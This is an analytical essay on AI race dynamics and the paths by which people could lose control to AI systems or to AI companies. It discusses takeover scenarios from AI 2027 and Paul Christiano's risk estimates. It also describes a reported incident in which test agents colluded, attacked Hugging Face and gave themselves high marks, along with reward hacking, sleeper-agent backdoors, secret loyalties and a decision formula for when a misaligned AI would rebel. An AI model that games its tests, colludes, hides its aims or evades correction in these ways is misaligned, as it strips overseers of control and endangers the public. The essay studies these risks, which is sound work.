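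In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind the race are true, the race is self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, its rivals have a reason to attack before that country finishes building it. An AI powerful enough to defeat a major state may also be too powerful for its makers to control. If they do control it, the few people in charge may no longer need to respect democratic limits on their power. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust, like the stag hunt in game theory, and that both would do better by cooperating to prevent superintelligence.

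Their argument works best against people who share Aschenbrenner's expectations. An official who sees AI as a valuable technology with military uses, as jet engines are, could want to stay ahead without believing in any of the three dangers they describe. But that official would also have no reason to believe that nothing else matters if China gets ahead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper also argues against a secret American crash programme, because China would notice the huge facilities and might respond with sabotage.

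Deterrence of this kind doesn't need a treaty, but states would have to know roughly how far their rivals had got. That seemed more feasible when progress depended mainly on enormous new data centres. METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and METR needed weeks of access inside the company to reach even an uncertain estimate. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so its government might miss a breakthrough or bomb a data centre because of a false alarm.

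All these arguments assume that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds little evidence that the Chinese government was making an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first, and argues that talk of a race could help create one. If American officials justify faster development and export controls by the need to beat China, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States is seeking dominance and try to match it, which would seem to confirm the American view.

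China's published plans fit his description better than Bessent's, though they don't settle the matter. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, with a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Neither plan resembles a crash programme for superintelligence. But some Chinese companies do have that ambition, and DeepSeek openly aims to build AGI. A government can also change its priorities before outsiders can detect it, and data centres built for ordinary AI can be used to train dangerous AI.

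China has also restricted its AI companies. The *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that two of the largest were withdrawing products to comply with new rules. This shows that the government will accept some commercial cost to control AI, but limiting how people use chatbots is much easier than giving up military or economic power to a rival.

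Chinese developers also appear to learn from American models. Goldstein recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying to keep up, an American slowdown would slow them too. They would close some of the gap, but they couldn't overtake by copying alone. How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing therefore depends on how much of China's progress is independent, which can't be determined from the accusation.

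The United States and China have started to talk about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Goldstein points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited the danger of nuclear war while competing fiercely elsewhere, because neither wanted a disaster.

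An incident channel could reduce the chance that one government mistakes an escaped AI for an attack by the other. It doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The United States hasn't offered to slow down if China does the same, so Bessent's claim about how China would respond has not been tested.

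## How people could lose control to AI systems

A race to build powerful AI is most dangerous if the winner's AI might stop obeying anyone. For AI systems to take over, roughly five things have to be true:

1. Developers build AI that is more capable than people.
2. Training gives some of these systems aims that their developers did not intend.
3. Systems with such aims can achieve more by evading correction.
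4. They have the means to prevail over people who resist.
5. People notice the danger, or act on it, too late.

The conclusion depends on all five, so it is less certain than any of them. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a similar argument into six steps. He gave the steps probabilities between 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

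If an AI takeover requires five steps, and each is about 87% likely given the ones before it, the chance of takeover is about 50%. If each is 68% likely, the chance is only 15%. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the chance of takeover.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story that splits into two endings in October 2027. In the ending called "race", AI takes over. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose models are named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

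| Date in the scenario | What happens | Step of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | China steals Agent-2. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and runs many thousands of copies as superhuman coders. | AI starts to surpass people |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher, and its copies make about a year's progress each week. | AI is more capable than people at the work that matters most |
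| September 2027 | Training has rewarded success more reliably than honesty. Agent-4 cares about doing its tasks well and advancing AI, and treats its other rules as a nuisance. | Its aims differ from the intended ones |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 to align Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. | It gains by evading correction |
| October 2027 | Researchers find signs of this, and a whistleblower tells the press. An oversight committee fears a Chinese rival two months behind, so it keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. | People notice but fail to act |
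| 2028 | Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government, and designs robots for new factories. | It acquires the means to prevail |
| 2029 | Agent-5 and China's AI, also misaligned, negotiate an apparent peace deal. Both countries adopt a joint successor that secretly serves the two AIs. | No rival AI is left to oppose it |
| 2030 | Robots can now run the economy, and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. | The takeover becomes visible |

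The committee's decision is probably the point of no return, more than two years before the killing. In between, the economy booms and most people are happy with the AI.

Agent-4 also has to give Agent-5 the aims it wants, which OpenBrain failed to do with Agent-4. Agent-4 might fail too, and Agent-5 could then end up loyal to neither of them. In the scenario, Agent-4 succeeds because it understands neural networks better than its makers do. If it failed, the takeover would be less orderly, but people wouldn't necessarily get control back.

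### Paul Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano made the most prominent recent case for taking such a takeover seriously in the Hinton Lectures, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind modern chatbots, and later headed safety at the American government's main AI agency. In September he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation also made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI's own board. In the lectures he speaks for himself, not for OpenAI.

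Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, as people do today. A president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly afterwards.

In September, he had already given figures for a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). One of the November figures comes from *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview by Patel (2026), and the rest come from the lectures.

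| When | Event | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
| September | Loss of control within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| November | AI takeover | About even | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| November | AI takeover within three years | "High risk" | All things considered |
| November | AI takeover within 6–12 months | "Meaningful risk" | All things considered |
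| November | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 | No slowdown |

His 15% and 50% estimates, given two months apart, aren't directly comparable. The 15% accounts for the chance that companies or governments slow down, while the 50% applies only if they don't even try to be careful. He also gave no date for the 50%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers go as fast as they can, and that the risk over three years is 50% if they do and 6% if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 15%, so both of his figures could be right. The one-in-three figure isn't comparable with either, because it concerns what AI could do and not whether it would try.

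His overall estimate probably did rise somewhat. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that over the same two months he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he had little confidence in. If all of the three-year risk depended on such an acceleration, and nothing else changed, that risk would rise from 15% to 20%.

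Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. AI would have to cause at least about 20% of deaths to exceed cancer's share, since some of the people it killed would otherwise have died of cancer. That figure is a lifetime risk, so it is consistent with a 15% risk over three years.

None of these figures comes from a model. Christiano said that any number is a subjective opinion, and that someone else might reasonably say 10% or 90%. His views have changed a lot since 2023, when he introduced an early version of the argument, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, as "a little bit on the crazier end". That year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of an AI that could build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star to collect its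 energy) at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. That milestone is very demanding, so these figures can't be compared directly with the recent ones.

### Will AI become more capable than people?

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, even though OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

Christiano's evidence that they will succeed is mostly recent progress. He cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. A year earlier, AI did less than 2% of them acceptably, and by November it did about 40%. He also thinks that AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and fears that machine learning could be next. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)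 notes his reservation that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power.

He thinks that if AI comes to do all AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In September he thought full automation might be several months to several years away.

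In a debate reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But the two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

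The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed the world greatly, but over decades, because people had to find uses for them, reorganise their work and learn what was safe. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and people to stay in charge of it.

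AI will probably spread slowly through hospitals and banks. But a takeover could start much earlier inside the AI companies, which adopt their own models first and can use new ones without a regulator's approval. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would then be weak evidence about the danger inside those companies, though it would still affect what a rebellious AI could control outside them.

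A later date for superhuman AI leaves more time to prepare but doesn't remove the danger. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that nothing limits AI to human-level ability, and that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal whenever it arrived.

### Will its aims differ from the intended ones?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get high scores on tasks. Their grading programs can't detect every trick, so training also strengthens the kinds of cheating that earn points. Penalising detected cheating may not solve this. Suppose an AI tries 100 crude cheats and 10 subtle ones, and the grader catches 90% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Ten crude cheats and eight subtle ones earn a reward, so the subtle share rises from 9% of attempts to 44% of the cheats that training reinforces. These numbers are invented, but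 Christiano says that models sometimes do learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

His main example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and gave themselves high marks.

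METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, so the incident is good evidence that training can produce aims that developers did not intend. It also showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate to pursue such an aim and harm outsiders in the process.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AI wants power. The agents' apparent aim was narrow and ended with the test, and nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that they wanted lasting control over anything. Christiano agrees that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to take over completely, and he considers both differences important. He thinks the attack otherwise followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's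 "dangerous moment"*, he called the harm from such incidents "very small-scale" but warned that more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might do irreversible harm.

How big a step it is from cheating to seeking power depends on what the agents learned. If they learned only to raise their score on the test in front of them, they have little reason to seek control of a government. But they may have learned to get what they want by controlling whatever judges them, and they would then have a reason to control people, who can change the tests. Their behaviour in July fits either explanation.

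Most AI models behave well most of the time, but Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this tells us about future AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects to the idea that training must produce a single-minded seeker of power. He thinks this is too simple because models pick up a complicated mixture of human-like motives from the text they learn from. He still considers misaligned AI a real danger, partly because such a mixture can be unpredictable.

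AI companies now train their agents heavily on long tasks with a score at the end. A model's good behaviour in conversation is weaker evidence of how it will behave on these tasks than of how it will behave in other conversations. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence. He told Reed (2026) that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' alignment plans will work.

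### Would AI gain by evading correction?

An AI with almost any long-term aim will achieve more of it if nobody switches it off or retrains it to pursue a different one. Systems with very different aims would therefore have the same reason to resist, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A system could have this reason without hating people or wanting to survive for its own sake.

Resistance is still a gamble. Suppose that an AI values complete freedom to pursue its aims at 1, a failed rebellion at 0, and what it can get by obeying at *h*. Rebelling pays only if

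chance of success > *h*

If *h* is 0.6, an AI with a 5% chance of rebelling successfully should obey, and one with a 70% chance should rebel, even if their aims are the same. This is one reason the good behaviour of today's AI is weak evidence about how its successors will behave. A misaligned system that is too weak to win has good reason to act like an aligned one.

By the same formula, a misaligned AI would be fairly safe if it cared only about finishing the current test, or if people would willingly give it nearly everything it wanted. In either case, *h* is close to 1 and the AI gains almost nothing by rebelling. The argument therefore applies only to AI with goals that extend well beyond a single task and that people would refuse to satisfy. Companies have a commercial reason to build agents that pursue goals for weeks, which makes the first condition more likely to be met. It is much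 harder to say whether those agents would also want more than people will give them.

AI systems could also have options other than open rebellion. Christiano expects them to reduce the risk of interference first. He thinks they would prefer people to be distracted, or to rely on tools the AI has already hacked, El Diario de Sonora reports.

### Could AI win?

In the second lecture, Christiano describes the advantages he thinks AI would have in hacking, politics and persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and developing new weapons. He describes a snowball effect in which AI takes control of one company, spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies until people no longer matter. He thinks that if recent progress continues, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster.

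People might also hand over much of this power themselves. A company or army that refuses to use AI could lose to one that uses it, so companies and armies have a reason to connect AI to their most important systems even if they don't fully trust it.

In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by its host, Liron Shapira, the cybersecurity expert Zack Korman said that humanity would "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". Shapira replied that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world. They were partly picturing different opponents, since a data centre full of Einsteins is a much weaker enemy than the one in Christiano's lecture.

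Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of Korman's point. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people are powerful mainly because of their technology, not their brains, and AI is one more technology that adds to human power. A highly intelligent AI without money, machines or legal authority can't do much, and people can refuse to give it those things. People would also have AI tools to defend themselves.

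The physical world is a serious obstacle for an AI. It runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain, using electricity that people supply. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to replace them would soon stop running, so the AI in *AI 2027* waits until 2030 to kill people. Until it has robots, an AI needs human help, which it can get by paying people, deceiving them or being useful to them. Christiano told Patel that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it.

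This obstacle matters more over short periods. Over ten years, an AI that people trusted could acquire plenty of robots and factories, but over 6–12 months it would have very few. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. To be unstoppable by late 2027, as Christiano defines it, AI would need a great deal of human support or a new weapon that it could produce quickly. Christiano thinks there is a meaningful risk of this but does not claim it is likely. This part of his case has the least direct evidence.

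Competing AIs might also keep each other in check. An AI that works for a bank has no obvious reason to help another AI steal from it. But if most of the world's AIs are copies of a few models, millions of the AIs that are supposed to act as guards would share any flaw in one of those models. Hundreds of the agents in July cooperated instead of reporting each other, which is some evidence for this worry. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports Christiano's view that using weaker models to supervise stronger ones has not yet proved effective.

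### Would people react in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people would find a misaligned AI before it could do much harm, because an organisation won't give an AI important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. They expect an AI that pursues its instructions in absurd ways to fail long before then. They regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can look for it in testing and after release. They also want protections that work even if alignment fails, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in ways to shut it off.

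This describes a careful buyer of AI well, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and had no customers, so the normal process of earning trust before release had not begun. Giving each system only the access it needs addresses that case better, although OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents and failed. A deceptive AI could also pass every trial on unimportant work, for the reason the formula above shows.

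Korman expects failures to happen early and often, which would give people many chances to learn. Shapira objected that he sees nobody at the AI companies with a working stop button. Korman answered that someone at another company could raise the alarm, and that if the developer could no longer stop its AI, the president could bomb it.

The response to the July attack partly supports Korman. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. But it took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI and METR published their investigations on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. At the pace that *AI 2027* imagines for September 2027, six years of ordinary progress would happen during a six-week investigation.

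Clear warnings may not come, or may not be enough to slow AI development. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* says some warning signs are likely but could be ambiguous, while companies have strong incentives to release AI quickly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks even the July attack was too small a shock to cause a meaningful slowdown. In the summary of his episode on the new Congress, listed alongside 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that this will probably take another warning at least as shocking.

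Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon. This only partly answers Christiano, who would count an AI takeover as the end of human self-determination even if most people survived.

Noticing the problem also helps only if somebody can fix it. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together might do better. If three each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But they may well fail for the same reason, such as an AI recognising when people are testing it. Christiano puts the chance that his own organisation's research will succeed closer to 10% than to 50%. The remaining hope is that AI itself will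 solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. That means trusting research by systems that may not be trustworthy, and he expects people will soon find much of that research extremely hard to follow.

He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that if China stole a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, the American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

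## How people could lose control to AI companies

If developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, a takeover by AI systems becomes unlikely, but whoever gives it orders could become extremely powerful. At first, those people would be a few executives and engineers at an AI company, perhaps with some government officials. They could take power quickly and deliberately, or everyone else could lose influence over many years without anyone planning it.

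A quick, deliberate seizure requires four things to be true:

1. AI can do the work for which people seeking power now need help from others.
2. It follows their orders even when the orders are illegal.
3. They have AI that nobody else can match, or hidden influence over AI that others rely on.
4. Nobody who could stop them finds out in time.

### Coups without accomplices

People who want to seize power need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to carry out their decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups can refuse. When hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, their coup collapsed within days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

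Suppose each person needed for a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it (an invented figure). A plot that needs 10 people stays secret 90% of the time, one that needs 100 stays secret 37% of the time, and one that needs 1,000 almost never stays secret. If AI can replace 990 of those 1,000 people, the chance of the plot staying secret rises back to 90%.

Leaders who try to seize power need help from people who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect AI to remove this protection. Once AI can fight, administer and do skilled work, leaders can replace those people with AI that won't refuse. This could help a head of government as much as the head of a company.

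Whether AI obeys an illegal order depends on how its developer trains it. Anthropic has written a "constitution" describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, which includes refusing to help anyone, even Anthropic, take power illegitimately. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so a reliable refusal would stop the whole AI workforce at once, whereas a human army might split. But if someone managed to train the refusal away, none of the copies would refuse. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully follow it.

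### Secret loyalties

The head of an AI company doesn't command an army but might supply AI to one. Davidson and colleagues therefore worry about secret loyalties, where an AI seems to serve its users but is loyal to someone else.

An insider might need to make only one model loyal to them. If that model helps train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and later versions may carry it into government offices and weapons without further action by the insider. The AI might not have to control most of an army either. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, provided they could keep other forces from intervening.

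Ordinary testing could easily miss a secret loyalty. If it affects the AI's behaviour in one situation out of a billion, a tester who tries a million random situations has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built simple versions of such a model for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour from the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find.

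Investigators do better if they can see how a developer trained a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there might be something to find, and nobody was destroying evidence. A company that had deliberately trained a hidden loyalty into a model could withhold the incriminating data from auditors.

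### Keeping the best AI inside the company

A company could also gain power by being the only one with very capable AI. Davidson and colleagues imagine a few people directing millions of systems that surpass everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. Fast progress makes such a gap more likely, because a lead of a few months then means a larger difference in capability.

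People could lose control to AI companies even if no one intends it, because companies have good reasons to hold back their strongest models. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at top AI companies consider certain models too powerful ever to release. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but also leaves the company as the model's only user.

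Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised safety policies that concentrate on testing models before release. Such testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but an AI model can do harm before it has any customers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, extended this concern to the power of AI companies. A company that automated its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else without the public or the government noticing, and companies' internal use of AI was hardly regulated.

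A secret project of this size would still leave some traces, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. But outsiders who noticed them would learn only that the company had computing power, which it could be using to serve customers. Outsiders can normally detect an expanding project from its hiring, but they would learn little that way if AI did the new work.

Using AI to seize power would also be dangerous for the plotters. According to one comment on *AI-Enabled Coups*, they would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. If the AI handed the power over as ordered, that would at least be some evidence that alignment had worked.

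### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In the second ending of *AI 2027*, called "slowdown", alignment succeeds but power still ends up with a small group. It splits from the "race" ending in October 2027, when OpenBrain's oversight committee decides to slow down instead of continuing to rely on Agent-4. Researchers cut off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, catch it lying and eventually shut it down. They go back to an older model and build a series of safer successors whose reasoning people can read.

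The slowdown reduces OpenBrain's lead over China. To make up for this, the president uses emergency powers to transfer most of the computing power of five other American AI companies to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, and its main American rivals drop out of the race.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence by 2028, directed by a committee of company leaders and government officials. Some of them realise how much power this gives them. AI 2027 points out that a few executives could even have given the AI a secret loyalty to themselves. In the story, things go fairly well: the United States makes a deal with China and most people become rich, though hardly anyone has a say in how the AI is used. AI 2027 doesn't recommend this course and says it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

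A co-author forecasts on Astral Codex Ten that a double-digit number of technology owners and members of the executive branch would hold this power by default, and would be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial". He calls this "technofeudalism".

Disagreement among the people who control an AI may protect everyone else, but how much depends on the AI's instructions. If an AI obeys the majority of a ten-member committee, six members can order it to ignore the other four, and then four of the remaining six can do the same to the other two. Requiring unanimity would prevent this but would also let any one member block an urgent order to shut the AI down. A rule that the AI must refuse any order to remove members or cancel elections would protect more people, as long as the committee couldn't change the rule.

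### When states and companies no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires no coup. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

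Each step can look harmless. A company that puts AI in charge of purchasing may only be keeping up with a competitor, and voters may welcome a ministry that uses AI to answer letters within a minute. The changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose influence this way, even if no AI tried to take power.

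Some governments that live on oil money neglect their citizens, whose work and taxes they hardly need. Economists call this part of the "resource curse". In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies a similar incentive to neglect people almost everywhere, because whoever owns AI will earn more from investing in it than from investing in people.

AI could shift bargaining power from citizens to AI companies, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A state collects 100 units of revenue, 60 of them from taxes on wages, so a general strike threatens 60% of its income. AI then raises its revenue to 200 units, but only 10 come from taxes on wages, so the same strike threatens 5%. The state could now afford to treat its citizens much better, but it has less to lose by treating them badly. If a few AI companies pay most of the other 190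 units, it also has a strong reason to keep those companies happy.

Norway became rich from oil and remained a generous democracy, so the curse isn't inevitable. Its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which supports Drago and Laine's advice to strengthen institutions early and to spread AI widely enough to make ordinary people more productive.

Another difficulty for the argument is that rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, partly because they vote, even though most no longer work. Voting could protect everyone else in the same way. But an election matters only if officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and a government that could replace all of them with AI might ignore the result more safely. In that case, slow disempowerment would make a sudden seizure of power easier.

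The routes to losing control differ in whether anyone plans them and in which protection fails.

| Route | Does someone plan it? | Protection that fails |
|---|---|---|
| An openly loyal AI workforce | Yes | Soldiers and staff can refuse orders |
| Secret loyalties | Yes | Users can tell whom their AI serves |
| Exclusive access | Not necessarily at first | Others have AI of similar ability |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Institutions need people to take part |
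| The intelligence curse | No | Owners and governments profit from investing in people |

Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse overlap, but they can differ in who keeps power. Under the intelligence curse, the owners of AI stay powerful because they no longer need other people. In gradual disempowerment, even the owners may lose influence, because a company that lets AI make its decisions can outcompete one whose owners insist on making their own.

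### The dispute over a "handover"

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should willingly give power to AI. On 25 November, Mills reported that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars. They think that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, keeping people in charge may be irrational or even unethical. Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

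Executives at other companies had already criticised such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said that curing cancer in return for losing "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that those who held it didn't always think a handover would be good.

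Dario Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduced in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "a terrible idea" to turn governance over to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks this argument applies to AI "word for word".

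Amodei distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He often, but not always, favours letting AI do such tasks. He doesn't expect that Claude could safely build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision, and he warned that people may be unable to trust AI's work on alignment. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

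The evidence that Anthropic plans a handover is weak. Mills' sources described what some employees believe, not company policy. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the slide came from Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the phrase about a god in a box appeared in brackets in a question about the company's vision for the coming years. It could have been a joke or a prompt for discussion.

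Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit his distinction. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research teams and give orders to people. A passage in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well, because it suggests a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He adds that they would take their standards from human values, but they would still decide who gets what, which is a large part of governing.

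Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate AI governing people from AI doing more of their work. Automating each task of government might be sensible, but officials could still end up approving drafts they can no longer judge. Amodei's reply answers the accusation that he wants a handover well, but it does not explain how to prevent one that nobody intends. Zvi suggests that if people can't avoid handing power to very powerful AI without doing something even worse, perhaps they shouldn't build it.

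*Obsolete* objects that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all, and doubts that any country's voters would choose a technology meant to replace their labour. In September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said he would to "the right combination of governments", then said he didn't know about handing it over, and suggested oversight or joint governance, which would take years. Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so it might come before democratic control is in place.

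He could reply that rivals would build it even if Anthropic stopped. That may be true, and it explains why the company takes part in the race, but it doesn't give the public a reason to accept the result.

If an AI obeys its developer, people who let it decide are giving power to that company, which can retrain it, but if nobody can retrain the AI, they are giving power to the AI itself. Amodei rejects both outcomes. He pointed out that *The Adolescence of Technology* warns against AI companies usurping power, and that the warning covers a company that would take power and give it to its AI.

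### What could stop a company

Amodei has also said he is deeply uncomfortable with how power became concentrated in the AI industry "overnight" and by accident (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Companies face several checks on their power, but some depend on promises, and others would weaken as AI replaced people.

Governments have the strongest powers. With legal authority, they can demand documents, fine a company, arrest its executives or seize its data centres. But they can use these powers only if they know that something is wrong and their police and soldiers don't rely on AI that the company secretly controls. In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A test for loss of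 control might reveal a secret loyalty if it checked for hidden aims. But a law that only blocked dangerous releases would not stop a company from using a model internally.

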